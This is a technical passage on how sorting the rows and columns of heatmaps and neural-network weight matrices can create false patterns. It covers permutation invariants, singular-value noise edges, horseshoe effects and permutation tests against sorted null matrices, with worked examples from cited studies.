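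*Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* describes a more demanding check. The researchers recorded cells in rats during delays of different lengths, then repeated the analysis after shifting each cell's activity by a random amount of time. In the shifted data, the order of the peaks during 10-second delays did not correlate with their order during 5-second delays (p = 0.29). Sorting can always produce a diagonal in the trials being sorted, but it cannot make the peaks in a second set of trials follow the same order.

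In *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex during navigation*, Kinkhabwala, Gu and colleagues (2020) recorded cells in mice on a virtual track and sorted them by how far their activity was shifted relative to the landmarks. The same sequence appeared at every landmark. When they moved each cell's periods of activity to random places on the track and sorted the result by the same rule, no obvious sequence appeared. Each cell's place in the order depended on a single shift, so random activity was unlikely to line up at several landmarks at once.

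A wide diagonal band can reflect smoothness within each row rather than a real sequence across rows. In a noise matrix with independent cells, the neighbours of a peak are ordinary, so sorting produces a ridge one cell wide. Brain recordings usually change smoothly over time, and researchers often smooth them further. Each row then has a broad peak, and sorting the rows by peak time produces a broad diagonal even if each row peaks at a random moment.

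### Matching the units of two networks

Researchers who compare two networks often pair the units one to one to maximize total similarity. If a heatmap of the similarities between the two networks gives each unit's row the same position as its partner's column, the pairs all lie on the diagonal, which is bright because the pairing was chosen to make those values high.

Suppose two unrelated networks each have 100 hidden units, and the similarities between their units, measured in standard deviations, behave like independent normal numbers. A simple matching goes through the first network's units in turn and pairs each with the most similar unit still available in the second. Although the number of candidates falls from 100 to one, the average similarity on the diagonal is still about 2.1. The best possible matching averages at least as much, but no more than 2.51, the expected maximum for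 each unit if partners could be reused. The diagonal therefore has a naive z-score of at least 21, even though no unit in one network corresponds to any unit in the other.

The absolute size of the similarities is more informative. Cosine similarity, a common measure, is 1 for two weight vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random vectors of 784 weights, it has a standard deviation of 1/√784 ≈ 0.036. The similarities along the false diagonal would average only about 0.08 or 0.09. The diagonal is almost invisible on a colour scale from −1 to 1, but it stands out if the software stretches the colours to fit the data.

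In an experiment by De Sousa Trias and colleagues, the diagonal is real. They shuffled the units of a trained network, so they knew the correct order, and then used cosine similarity to find each unit's original place. An unchanged unit has a similarity of 1 with its own copy, far higher than chance would produce. Even after further training changed the weights a little, the method returned every unit in the tested layer to its original place in all nine network designs.

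De Sousa Trias and colleagues also found each unit's best match independently, so several units could share the same match. With two unrelated networks of 100 units each, many units would share a match, and only about 63 units in the second network would be matched. If every unit has a different match, that is therefore evidence of a real correspondence, whereas one-to-one matching guarantees this result even for unrelated networks.

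Two networks trained separately on the same task fall between these cases. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) matched the units of such pairs and measured how much closer the weights became.

| Data | Network | Reduction in distance between the weights | Test accuracy of the averaged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | VGG11 | 6.6% | 85.5% |
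| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 7.0% | 88.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | 17.9% | 88.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Fully connected | 20.3% | 98.4% |

Matching is certain to reduce the distance between weights somewhat. It would bring the weights of the two random networks above about 4 per cent closer, so a small reduction is weak evidence of shared units. The last column is much more convincing because Ito and colleagues averaged each pair of weights after matching to make a new network, and it performed well. They attribute this to the alignment of a few directions that dominate each layer's output. Most individual weights remained far apart, so a bright diagonal in these networks need not mean that each unit has a close match in the other network.

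### The orderedness of recurrent networks

Sorting can also concentrate weight on one side of the diagonal. This affects the measure of one-way flow that Song applied to small recurrent networks. Because the array lists outputs first and inputs last, a cell above the diagonal carries a signal towards the outputs, and a cell below it carries a signal back. The score, called orderedness, is

O(W) = 1 − min (L/S),

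where L is the total absolute weight below the diagonal, S is the total absolute weight in the matrix, and the minimum covers every order of the hidden units. A score of 1 means that some order leaves no backward connections.

The stored order cannot affect this score, but the score still rewards a favourable order found after the fact, and untrained networks with random weights already score 0.672 ± 0.050. (The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten random starts.)

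In the default network for Song's first task, random weights in any fixed order would score about 0.69 on average, rather than 0.5, because the diagonal and all weights from the inputs count as forward. The network has one output, five hidden units and two inputs, so its matrix has 6 rows and 8 columns. Only 15 of the 48 cells lie below the diagonal, which leaves 33 forward cells and an average score of 33/48 ≈ 0.69.

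Choosing the best of the 5! = 120 orders should raise the average further, to roughly 0.76 for normal weights. The reported 0.672 is lower than the definition and the default settings imply, and the paper does not explain why. One possible explanation is that the calculation left out the two input columns, which would give an expected score just under 0.7. The baseline also depends on the size of the network. For the second task, with ten hidden units, a fixed order would give 88/143 ≈ 0.62.

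Song then measured how training and pruning (removing weights) changed the score on two tasks. In XOR, the network has to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. In Sine, it has to average the sines of two numbers. The table shows the change in orderedness.

| Change to the weights | Untrained | Trained on XOR | Trained on Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.032 ± 0.047 | 0.023 ± 0.033 |
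| Random pruning, with probability 0.5 | 0.170 ± 0.062 | 0.243 ± 0.082 | 0.104 ± 0.047 |
| Keeping the largest half | 0.039 ± 0.032 | 0.116 ± 0.060 | 0.086 ± 0.037 |
| Approaching the largest half gradually | 0.038 ± 0.025 | 0.149 ± 0.073 | 0.086 ± 0.037 |
| Shrinking weights below the diagonal | 0.328 ± 0.050 | 0.280 ± 0.045 | 0.343 ± 0.026 |

The last row is unsurprising because that method directly weakens the connections that lower the score. Random pruning is more informative because it adds 0.170 to the score even in networks that have learned nothing. Song calls this an artefact of the mathematical definition.

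Random pruning causes the artefact because it often removes one of the two connections between a pair of hidden units. The search can then try to order the pair so that the remaining connection points forward. When both connections are present, at least one must point backward. If their weights are normally distributed, the weaker one accounts for 29 per cent of the pair's total weight on average. After half the weights are removed at random, both connections survive in only a quarter of the pairs. The weight that must point backward then falls to about 15 per cent of the total, or slightly more where three or more units form a loop.

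Song's main claim is that training combined with pruning methods that keep the largest weights can produce directed flow. On XOR, these methods raised orderedness by 0.116 and 0.149 in trained networks, compared with about 0.04 in untrained ones, which supports an effect beyond pruning alone. The evidence for Sine is weaker because the untrained networks used the XOR settings and so had half as many hidden units as the trained ones.

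When the random starting weights were drawn from a uniform rather than a normal distribution, training without pruning raised the orderedness score by about 0.075 on both tasks, nearly as much as pruning the smallest weights did on Sine. Song found no clear relation between orderedness and the number of hidden units, and considered the results too variable for firm conclusions about how heavily to prune. Random pruning alone can raise an untrained network's score above 0.8, which would look like strong evidence of one-way flow to someone who expected 0.5.

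### When a real order looks like a curve

The horseshoe effect is the opposite error. The items have a real order along one line, but a plot shows them as a curve, which readers can easily mistake for evidence of two separate factors. The statistician David Kendall discovered the effect while working on seriation in archaeology.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, explain how it arises. Multidimensional scaling turns a table of dissimilarities into a map on which similar items lie close together. Suppose that the items are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, and that the dissimilarity between two items at distance d is

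1 − e⁻ᵈ.

This is close to d for near neighbours but levels off for distant items. Many real measures also level off, because moving two items further apart hardly changes the measurement once they have almost nothing in common.

The levelling off bends the line. The two ends have a dissimilarity of 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63, and the midpoint has a dissimilarity of 1 − e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.39 from each end. On a straight line, the two halves would add up to the whole, but 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78, which is more than 0.63. A map can match all three dissimilarities only if the midpoint lies off the line between the ends.

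For many items, Diaconis and colleagues prove that the first two map coordinates of an item at position x are approximately proportional to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)).

| Position on the line | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.79 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.96 | −1.00 |

The map also multiplies each coordinate by a constant, which stretches the curve sideways. The second coordinate contrasts the middle of the line with its ends and adds no information about the items. Sorting a heatmap's hidden units by this coordinate would place units from opposite ends of the line next to each other and could suggest a group that doesn't exist.

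Even the first coordinate peaks at position 0.93 and then falls, so sorting by it would mix up the items near each end. Following the curve from one end to the other recovers the full order, but not its direction. The Fiedler vector used in spectral ordering does not reverse like this when a perfect order exists.

Diaconis and colleagues tested the explanation on 401 members of the United States House of Representatives, using 669 votes from 2005. They compared each pair of members by the share of votes on which the two disagreed. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. A model with two separate groups, each arranged along a line, predicted this shape.

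The researchers then compared the order along the curves with ratings of how liberal each member was. The two mostly matched, but some Republicans with similar ratings were far apart. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht had each taken the liberal side on 3 of the 20 votes used for one rating, but never on the same vote. They ranked 248th and 373rd on the map. The order reflected real voting patterns, but it did not simply run from liberal to conservative.

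## Which properties of a weight matrix do not depend on order?

A permutation invariant is a quantity that has the same value for every allowed order of rows and columns. Sorting cannot change it, so an unusual value cannot be a seriation artefact. The invariants below run from coarse to fine, starting with the histogram of the weights, which does not depend on their arrangement. Each one misses some kinds of structure.

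Most of the examples use 100 by 100 matrices of unit noise, meaning independent standard normal values. The main test pattern is a real checkerboard of contrast 0.3. Its rows and columns each fall into two equal groups, and its cells average 0.3 or −0.3 depending on their block. The rows and columns are in random order, so the unsorted heatmap shows only speckle.

### Histograms and norms

A histogram of the entries shows whether a few weights are much larger than the rest, whether many are exactly zero, and whether positive weights outnumber negative ones. Shuffling the entries among the cells does not change the histogram, so it cannot show how they are arranged.

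The checkerboard hardly affects the histogram. Half of the values have a mean of 0.3 and half have a mean of −0.3, and together they look like a single normal distribution with standard deviation √1.09 ≈ 1.04. Excess kurtosis, a measure of shape that is 0 for a normal distribution, would be about −0.014, which is smaller than the chance variation of about 0.05 in a sample of 10,000 normal values.

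The norm of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Reordering the rows and columns changes the order of the row norms and column norms but not their values. These norms can reveal units whose weights are unusually strong or weak. In the noise matrix, row norms have a mean of about 10 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the standard deviation stays close to 0.71 for longer rows. A much wider spread means that the units differ in strength by more than chance would produce.

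The checkerboard raises all row norms equally, to about 10.4, so their spread hardly changes. A row norm measures the total strength of a unit's weights, whereas the checkerboard depends on which units the strong weights connect.

### Singular values and the noise edge

Any matrix can be split into a sum of simple patterns,

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each u is a unit vector with one coordinate per row, each v is a unit vector with one coordinate per column, and the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … measure the strength of each pattern. Reordering the matrix reorders the coordinates of u and v but leaves the singular values unchanged.

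Without noise, the checkerboard is a single pattern. Each of its unit vectors has 100 coordinates of equal size whose squares add up to 1, so each coordinate is ±0.1. The product of a row coordinate and a column coordinate is ±0.01, so a contrast of 0.3 requires a singular value of 30.

Noise has singular values too, but they stay within a predictable range. In a large n by m matrix of unit noise, they fill the interval from |√m − √n| to √m + √n. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how their squares are distributed within it. For a square matrix, the density of singular values at s is

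√(4n − s²) / (πn),

which falls to zero at the noise edge, 2√n. The edge is 20 for a 100 by 100 matrix. For a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, the singular values run from 32 to 96. If the noise has a standard deviation other than 1, all these limits are multiplied by it.

Adding a pattern to the noise does not always push a singular value past the edge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove that there is a threshold. Let the noise matrix have n rows and m ≥ n columns, let c = n/m, and let θ be the strength of the pattern divided by √m. If θ is greater than c^(1/4), the largest singular value of a large matrix is close to

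√m · √((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)/θ²).

Otherwise it stays at the noise edge. For a square matrix, this means that a pattern of strength s₀ > √n produces an outlier at

s₀ + n/s₀.

The checkerboard of contrast 0.3 produces an outlier at 30 + 100/30 ≈ 33.3, well above the edge. A checkerboard of contrast 0.1 has a strength of 10, which equals √n, so neither it nor any weaker one produces an outlier.

Their theorem also gives the overlap between the top singular vector and the true pattern. For a square matrix, the squared overlap is 1 − n/s₀² above the threshold and zero below it. Nadakuditi and Newman also calculated how many nodes the signs of the leading eigenvector classify correctly in networks with two groups. Their predictions agreed closely with simulated networks of 100,000 nodes, except very near the threshold. The last column of this table gives the result of the same calculation for the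 rows of the 100 by 100 matrix.

| Contrast | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the true pattern | Rows in the correct group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.12 | 20.3 | 0.31 | 75% |
| 0.15 | 21.7 | 0.56 | 87% |
| 0.20 | 25 | 0.75 | 96% |
| 0.30 | 33.3 | 0.89 | 99.8% |

These values are for large matrices. At this size, the largest singular value of pure noise is typically 19.6, give or take about 0.4, so a value of 20.3 would not be convincing evidence of a pattern. The checkerboard that sorting produces from pure noise comes from a singular value at the edge, so this check identifies it as noise.

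A small block can be real without producing an outlier among the singular values. A k by k block with mean μ has a strength of kμ, which must exceed √512 ≈ 22.6 to produce an outlier in a 512 by 512 matrix of unit-variance noise. A 10 by 10 block with a mean of 2 has a strength of 20, so the largest singular value stays at the edge of the noise spectrum. But noise alone rarely produces a block of that size with a mean above 1.35, so a search for bright blocks could still provide strong evidence that the block is real.

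An outlier doesn't always indicate groups either, because the same theorem covers any single pattern, including one very large weight. If the units differ widely in norm, the edge moves, so comparing a trained matrix with the edge for equal, independent weights can be misleading.

### Why singular values cannot identify units

If U and V are orthogonal matrices, which represent rotations and reflections, then UWVᵀ also has the same singular values as W. Permutation matrices are a special case of orthogonal matrices. A rotation usually replaces each row with a mixture of many rows, so patterns no longer correspond to particular units.

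No test based only on singular values can distinguish these three patterns of strength 30 after Gaussian noise is added: the checkerboard, a single weight of 30 with zeros everywhere else, and the product of two random unit vectors, in which the units vary continuously and form no groups. Some rotation turns each pattern into any other, and rotating Gaussian noise leaves its distribution unchanged. With the noise added, all three matrices therefore have a largest singular value of about 33.

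The participation ratio of a singular vector can. For a unit vector u, it is

1 / Σᵢ uᵢ⁴,

which estimates how many units contribute to the pattern. It is 1 if one unit has all the weight and n if all units contribute equally. A random direction in 100 dimensions has a participation ratio of about 34, give or take 5, because some of its coordinates are much larger than others. The table compares the matrices after adding noise. The figures after ± are standard deviations across rows.

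| Matrix | Histogram | Row norms | Largest singular value | Participation ratio of its row vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | Normal | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 20 | 34 |
| Noise and checkerboard | Nearly normal | 10.4 ± 0.7 | 33 | 70 |
| Noise and one weight of 30 | One extreme value | One of about 32, the rest about 10 | 33 | 1.3 |
| Noise and random pattern | Nearly normal | 10.4 ± 1.0 | 33 | 34 |

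The checkerboard's ratio is 70 rather than 100 because noise makes the coordinates unequal. A ratio of 70 does not prove there are two groups, but a histogram of the coordinates can support that reading. The histogram has two separate humps for this checkerboard, near −0.09 and 0.09, and one for the random pattern, whatever the order of the units.

Participation ratios are useful for ordinary hidden units because the activation function acts on each unit separately. They are less meaningful for axes that can be rotated without changing the network's output, such as the residual stream of many transformers, because an equivalent model could have a very different ratio. In an attention head, mixing the value dimensions can change even the singular values of the value matrix.

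### Counting polynomial invariants

A more systematic approach is to list every polynomial in the weights that reordering leaves unchanged. In such a polynomial, two products of weights must have the same coefficient if a reordering can turn one into the other. We can therefore count these invariants by counting the kinds of product that reordering cannot turn into each other.

If rows and columns can be permuted independently, any weight can move to any position. A linear function of the weights that is unchanged by every such permutation must therefore give all weights the same coefficient. The only such function, up to a constant factor, is the sum of all weights.

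For a product of two weights, reordering cannot change whether they share a row or whether they share a column. Two yes-or-no properties give four kinds of product and therefore four quadratic invariants. These can be written as:

- the sum of the squared weights, Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ²
- the sum of the squared row totals, Σᵢⱼₖ WᵢⱼWᵢₖ
- the sum of the squared column totals, Σᵢⱼₖ WᵢⱼWₖⱼ
- the square of the grand total, Σᵢⱼₖₗ WᵢⱼWₖₗ

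Under a joint permutation, diagonal cells stay on the diagonal, so there are two linear invariants, Σᵢ Wᵢᵢ and Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ. We can group the quadratic products by how many different units they involve. In this table, different letters stand for different units.

| Units involved | Kinds of product | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wᵢᵢ² | 1 |
| 2 | WᵢᵢWⱼⱼ, WᵢᵢWᵢⱼ, WᵢᵢWⱼᵢ, Wᵢⱼ², WᵢⱼWⱼᵢ | 5 |
| 3 | WᵢᵢWⱼₖ, WᵢⱼWᵢₖ, WᵢⱼWₖⱼ, WᵢⱼWⱼₖ | 4 |
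| 4 | WᵢⱼWₖₗ | 1 |

There are 11 kinds of product in total. Each can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each unit and an arrow from i to j for each weight Wᵢⱼ in the product. WᵢⱼWⱼᵢ becomes two arrows in opposite directions between the same units, and WᵢⱼWⱼₖ becomes a path through three units. When rows and columns are permuted independently, the graph needs two kinds of dot, one for rows and one for columns.

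The number of invariants grows quickly with the number of weights multiplied together in each. In the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), *A007716* lists the counts for permuting rows and columns independently, and *A052171* lists those for applying the same permutation to both. These counts hold when the matrix is large enough for all the indices to differ.

| Order | Independent permutation | Joint permutation |
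|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 52 |
| 4 | 33 | 296 |

Invariant polynomials of high enough degree can distinguish any two matrices that are not reorderings of each other. However, there are far too many to compute them all, and many high-degree ones depend heavily on a few extreme weights.

The quadratic invariants do not reveal the checkerboard. Its positive and negative cells cancel in every row and column, so it does not change the row, column or grand totals. It raises the sum of squares by 9 per cent, but slightly stronger noise would do the same.

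One of the fourth-order invariants does detect it:

Σᵢⱼₖₗ WᵢⱼWₖⱼWₖₗWᵢₗ.

Each term in the sum is the product of the four cells where two rows cross two columns. In a checkerboard, the signs of these four cells always multiply to +1, so the checkerboard's contributions add up instead of cancelling. The expected sum is about 3.18 million, 33 per cent more than the 2.39 million expected for noise of the same overall variance. Chance variation is only about 1 per cent for matrices scaled to the same sum of squares.

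This sum also equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, so rotation leaves it unchanged. Other fourth-order permutation invariants change under rotation. For example, Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ⁴ is about 35,000 for the noisy checkerboard but about 845,000 for the matrix with one weight of 30.

### A thirteen-parameter model of trained weights

The low-order invariants can also be the basis of a statistical model. A general normal distribution over 10 by 10 matrices has 100 linear and 5,050 quadratic parameters. If every joint permutation must leave the probabilities unchanged, only 2 linear and 11 quadratic parameters remain. Ramgoolam (2018), in *Permutation Invariant Gaussian Matrix Models*, solved this 13-parameter model and calculated its predicted averages for the quadratic invariants and some cubic and quartic ones.

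Hirst and Ramgoolam fitted the model to small networks they had trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained 1,000 networks from normally distributed starting weights and another 1,000 from uniformly distributed ones. Each network had three hidden layers of 10 units, 10 outputs and no biases, so the three weight matrices after the input layer were all 10 by 10. Average test accuracy was 89 per cent for the normal start and 90 per cent for the uniform start.

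For each matrix position and each stage of training, they averaged the 13 linear and quadratic invariants over the 1,000 networks and used the averages to set the model's parameters. They then used the fitted model to predict 39 cubic and quartic invariants that were not used in the fit. Accurate predictions would suggest that the weights, though no longer independent, were still approximately normal.

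Training moved the weights far from their starting distribution. Before training, the linear and quadratic invariants differed from their expected values by about one standard error on average. After 50 passes through the data, the average difference was 64 standard errors for networks with normally distributed starting weights and 234 for those with uniformly distributed ones. The difference was largest in the last matrix. The sum of squared weights changed most, rising from 10 to 27 in the last matrix of the networks with a normal start.

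The fitted model did much better. After training, its predictions for all 39 cubic and quartic invariants were off by less than one standard deviation. But Hirst and Ramgoolam used the standard deviation across individual networks, which makes the test lenient because the standard error of an average over 1,000 networks is about 32 times smaller. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations would be about six standard errors. The results show that the model's errors are small compared with the differences between networks, but they don't show that the weights follow a normal distribution exactly.

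Hirst and Ramgoolam also did not test the sum over two rows and two columns that detects a checkerboard. That sum has four different indices, while their 39 invariants have either one or two or close to the maximum number, which is six for cubic products and eight for quartic ones. Their good fit is therefore weak evidence against groups of units within individual networks.

The model also assumes joint permutation, where rows and columns are reordered in the same way, as in a recurrent layer. In a matrix between two different hidden layers, rows and columns can be permuted independently. Joint permutations are a special case of independent ones, so the assumption holds for the first two matrices, though it is weaker than it could be. It does not hold for the third matrix, where one axis stands for the ten digits.

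Under independent permutation, five of the 13 parameters must be zero and another four must be equal, which leaves one mean and four variances. The published estimates fit this pattern well. The table shows the variance parameters after training from the normal start, before which they were all about 0.10.

| Matrix | Grand total | Row totals | Column totals | Four parameters that should be equal |
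|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Second | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Third | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.28, 0.27 |

The five parameters that should be zero were all below 0.015 in size, roughly what chance would produce, so a five-parameter model would probably have described these matrices about as well. The table also shows a small effect of training that does not depend on order. In the first two matrices, row and column totals vary less than they would if the weights were independent with the same overall variance.

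Hirst and Ramgoolam name rectangular matrices, with rows and columns permuted independently, as the next step. *String theory mathematics and matrix data analysis* (Ramgoolam, 2026) still lists this as a possible extension. Most weight matrices between layers are rectangular, including the first one in these networks, which the study left out for that reason.

The model fitted less well in wider networks. Hirst and Ramgoolam trained further networks with two equally wide hidden layers of 10, 40, 160 or 640 units, and examined the matrix between those layers. The networks' average accuracy at these widths was 89, 97, 98 and 98 per cent, so the model worked best for the least accurate networks. By far the largest errors were in Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ³ and Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ⁴, but the model predicted some other invariants well at every width.

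Both sums depend only on the histogram of the weights, since shuffling the weights among the cells would not change either sum. The clearest failure therefore concerns the values of individual weights, which no longer follow a normal distribution, and gives little information about how the weights are arranged. A similar problem appeared before training in the networks whose weights were initialized from a uniform distribution. A uniform variable has a smaller average fourth power than a normal variable with the same variance, so the model overestimated Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ⁴ by about two thirds.

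Penalising large weights during training kept the sum of squares closer to its starting value but made the predictions for the third and fourth powers worse, with some errors above one standard deviation.

### A picture that needs no sorting

Invariants can be drawn directly, which avoids having to choose an order for the units. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, designed such a picture to compare networks with different architectures. The method has four steps:

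1. Write all the weights and biases of a network as one long list, from the first layer to the last.
2. Cut the list into 32 consecutive windows of equal length.
3. Count how many values in each window fall into each of 32 bins between −5 and 5, and divide by the total.
4. Stack the 32 histograms as the rows of a grid, and colour the cells by the share of values they contain.

The result looks like a heatmap, but both of its axes have a real order. Network depth increases from top to bottom, and weight value increases from left to right. A bright area that widens towards the bottom therefore means that later layers have a wider spread of weights.

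Eilertsen and colleagues computed these pictures for 13,000 trained convolutional networks. Simple classifiers could predict a network's training choices from them, including its dataset, optimiser, activation function and initialisation scheme. Overall, these classifiers predicted much better than those based on resampled raw weights or a few summary statistics. The networks also formed distinct clusters, partly by initialisation scheme, on a map that placed those with similar pictures close together.

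Reordering the units can still change the picture, because the edge of a window can cut through a layer, and some weights then move from one window to the next. Eilertsen and colleagues measured this by making ten reordered copies of each network, with compensating changes in the next layer. They divided the typical distance between the pictures of two copies by the distance between different networks, so a perfect invariant would score 0. Their standard picture scored 0.11, compared with 0.25 for resampled raw weights.

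A set of 16 summary statistics scored 0.02. The score was above zero probably because half of them describe the differences between neighbouring weights in the list, which depend on order.

Drawing one histogram per layer would make the picture exactly invariant, but it requires knowing where each layer begins. Eilertsen and colleagues wanted a method that works without this information. Someone studying a single network usually has the layer boundaries, so one histogram per layer is the better choice there.

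Like any histogram, the picture cannot show which units a weight connects. Two networks trained on MNIST had similar pictures and fell in the same cluster, but one classified 99.0 per cent of the test images correctly and the other 19.6 per cent.

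## What should a reordered heatmap be compared with?

A sorted heatmap should be compared with sorted heatmaps of matrices that lack the structure in question, such as groups of units. A rule for generating these matrices is called a null model. The unsorted version of the same matrix is a poor comparison because even pure noise looks more organised after sorting.

### Sorting the null matrices too

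The test has five steps:

1. Choose a score for the pattern, such as the contrast of a checkerboard or the path length between neighbouring rows.
2. Sort the real matrix and record its score.
3. Generate N null matrices.
4. Sort each null matrix with the same method and settings, and record its score.
5. Count how many null matrices score at least as well as the real one. Call this number b.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Ojala (2011), in *Randomization Algorithms for Assessing the Significance of Data Mining Results*, insists that the analyst repeat the whole procedure on every random dataset and not reuse the groups found in the real one. In his example, he divided the rows of a nine-by-eight table of zeros and ones into two clusters with the k-means algorithm, which tries to keep each row close to the average of its cluster. The error was 9.2, which means little by itself, so he generated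 999 random tables with the same row and column totals and clustered each one afresh. Their average error was 11.4, and only eight had an error as low as the real table's.

A reordered heatmap should be compared with noise matrices sorted in the same way. In a 100 by 100 noise matrix, the false checkerboard has a contrast of about 0.125, which is the average for sorted noise, give or take about 0.006. If the sorting is ignored, that contrast appears to be 12.5 standard deviations from zero. A real checkerboard of contrast 0.3 still has a contrast of about 0.30 after sorting, far outside the range for sorted noise.

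The test does not depend on the order in which the software stored the units. If the sorting method always finds the best possible order, the score is

max s(PWQᵀ),

where s is the score and the maximum covers all permutations P and Q. Shuffling W beforehand doesn't change the set of matrices in this search, so it cannot change the maximum. The optimised score is therefore a permutation invariant, even though the score of any particular picture is not.

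Most programs sort with heuristics, whose results can depend on the starting order. Shuffling the rows and columns of every matrix before sorting, including the real one, removes any advantage the real matrix gets from its original order. If the analyst keeps the best of 20 random starts for the real matrix, each null matrix needs the best of 20 as well. If the analyst tries four clustering methods and publishes the clearest picture, that choice is part of the sorting, so each null matrix should also be sorted with all four methods and the clearest result kept.

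### How many null matrices are enough?

The p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + N).

If the null model is correct, the real matrix comes from the same process as the N null matrices, so its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. In Ojala's example, p = (1 + 8)/(1 + 999) = 0.009.

With 50 null matrices, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Any real score above the best null score gets this value, no matter how far above it is, so it helps to report the mean and spread of the null scores as well. The p-value is also noisy. If the true value is 0.05, the fraction of null matrices that score higher than the real one has a standard deviation of about 0.03 with 50 null matrices and 0.007 with 999.

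Many analysts use b/N instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this increases false positives. With 50 null matrices and a threshold of 0.02, using b/N gives a false-positive rate of 2/51, almost twice the intended 2 per cent. The error matters most when someone runs many tests. They consider a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

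A large model has the same problem, because it contains many weight matrices. Suppose someone tests 100 of them and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false positive. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test requires p ≤ 0.0005. Reaching that threshold takes at least 1,999 null matrices for each weight matrix.

According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula with the added ones is exact if the random permutations give distinct scores and none reproduces the original. If repeats are possible, it is slightly too cautious, but this makes no practical difference for a hidden layer of ordinary size. With a 2 by 2 matrix, however, no number of shuffles could give strong evidence, because its four values have 24 arrangements and only six remain distinct once the rows and columns can be reordered.

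### What each null model keeps

A p-value is calculated under one null model, and *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) warns that different ways of permuting the same data can give quite different results. This table lists five null models for a weight matrix.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian values | Matrix size, mean and standard deviation | The weights are not plain Gaussian noise |
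| Entry shuffle | Every value, and so the histogram | The positions of the values matter |
| Norm-preserving randomisation | Row and column norms | Strong and weak units alone do not explain the score |
| Random rotation | Singular values | The pattern is tied to individual units |
| Untrained network | Architecture and initialisation | Training changed the score |

Gaussian noise is the easiest null model to reject, so rejecting it is the least informative. A few very large weights can be enough to reject it, wherever they are in the matrix. The entry shuffle rules out that explanation because it keeps the same weights and moves them to random cells. In a recurrent matrix, the diagonal cells hold the self-connections, so they should be shuffled only among themselves.

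A random rotation keeps the strength of every pattern but spreads it over mixtures of units. For the noisy checkerboard of contrast 0.3, entry shuffles have a sorted contrast of about 0.13, and rotated copies have about 0.21, give or take 0.01. The checkerboard itself scores 0.30, higher than both. A random pattern of the same strength but with no groups scores about 0.21, so it would easily exceed the entry shuffles but not the rotated copies.

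A single extreme weight can lead to rejection of the rotation null even when no groups exist, because rotation spreads that weight over the whole matrix. The score must therefore be chosen so that one extreme weight cannot cause a rejection. On axes that can be rotated without changing the network's output, such as the value dimensions of an attention head, a rejection describes only the stored version of the network.

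The untrained network is the natural comparison for a claim about learning. It also accounts for any structure that the initialisation scheme or the storage layout creates. But training usually changes the overall scale of the weights, so a score that depends on scale will change even if nothing else does. Dividing each matrix by its standard deviation before scoring avoids this.

### A bright corner without any groups

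Suppose that every weight is a product of three numbers,

Wᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼeᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is the strength of receiving unit i, bⱼ is the strength of sending unit j, and the eᵢⱼ are independent standard normal values. Some units have larger weights than others, but no receiver has a preference for any particular sender.

Suppose 20 of the 100 rows have aᵢ = 2 and the others have aᵢ = 1, and the columns follow the same rule. Sorting rows and columns by mean absolute weight gathers the strong rows at the top and the strong columns on the left. The weights in the top left corner have a standard deviation of 4, compared with 1 in most of the matrix. A heatmap of absolute weights therefore shows a bright corner, which a reader could easily mistake for a group of 20 receivers connected selectively to 20 particular senders.

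The entry shuffle does not prevent this mistake. The table gives approximate expected values for the sorted matrix and two null models. For the rescaled shuffle, the analyst divides each weight by aᵢbⱼ, shuffles the results, and multiplies the value in each cell by the aᵢbⱼ for that cell's position.

| Matrix | Mean absolute weight in the 20 by 20 corner | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Product matrix | 3.2 | 44 |
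| After an entry shuffle | 1.5 | 32 |
| After a rescaled shuffle | 3.2 | 44 |

The corner mean has a standard deviation of only about 0.06 across the shuffled matrices, so the real corner is almost 30 standard deviations brighter than the shuffled average. The singular value also lies far above the noise edge for equal variances. Both results are misleading, because the matrix contains no pattern beyond the strengths of its units. The rescaled shuffle reproduces both numbers, which shows that unequal strengths explain them.

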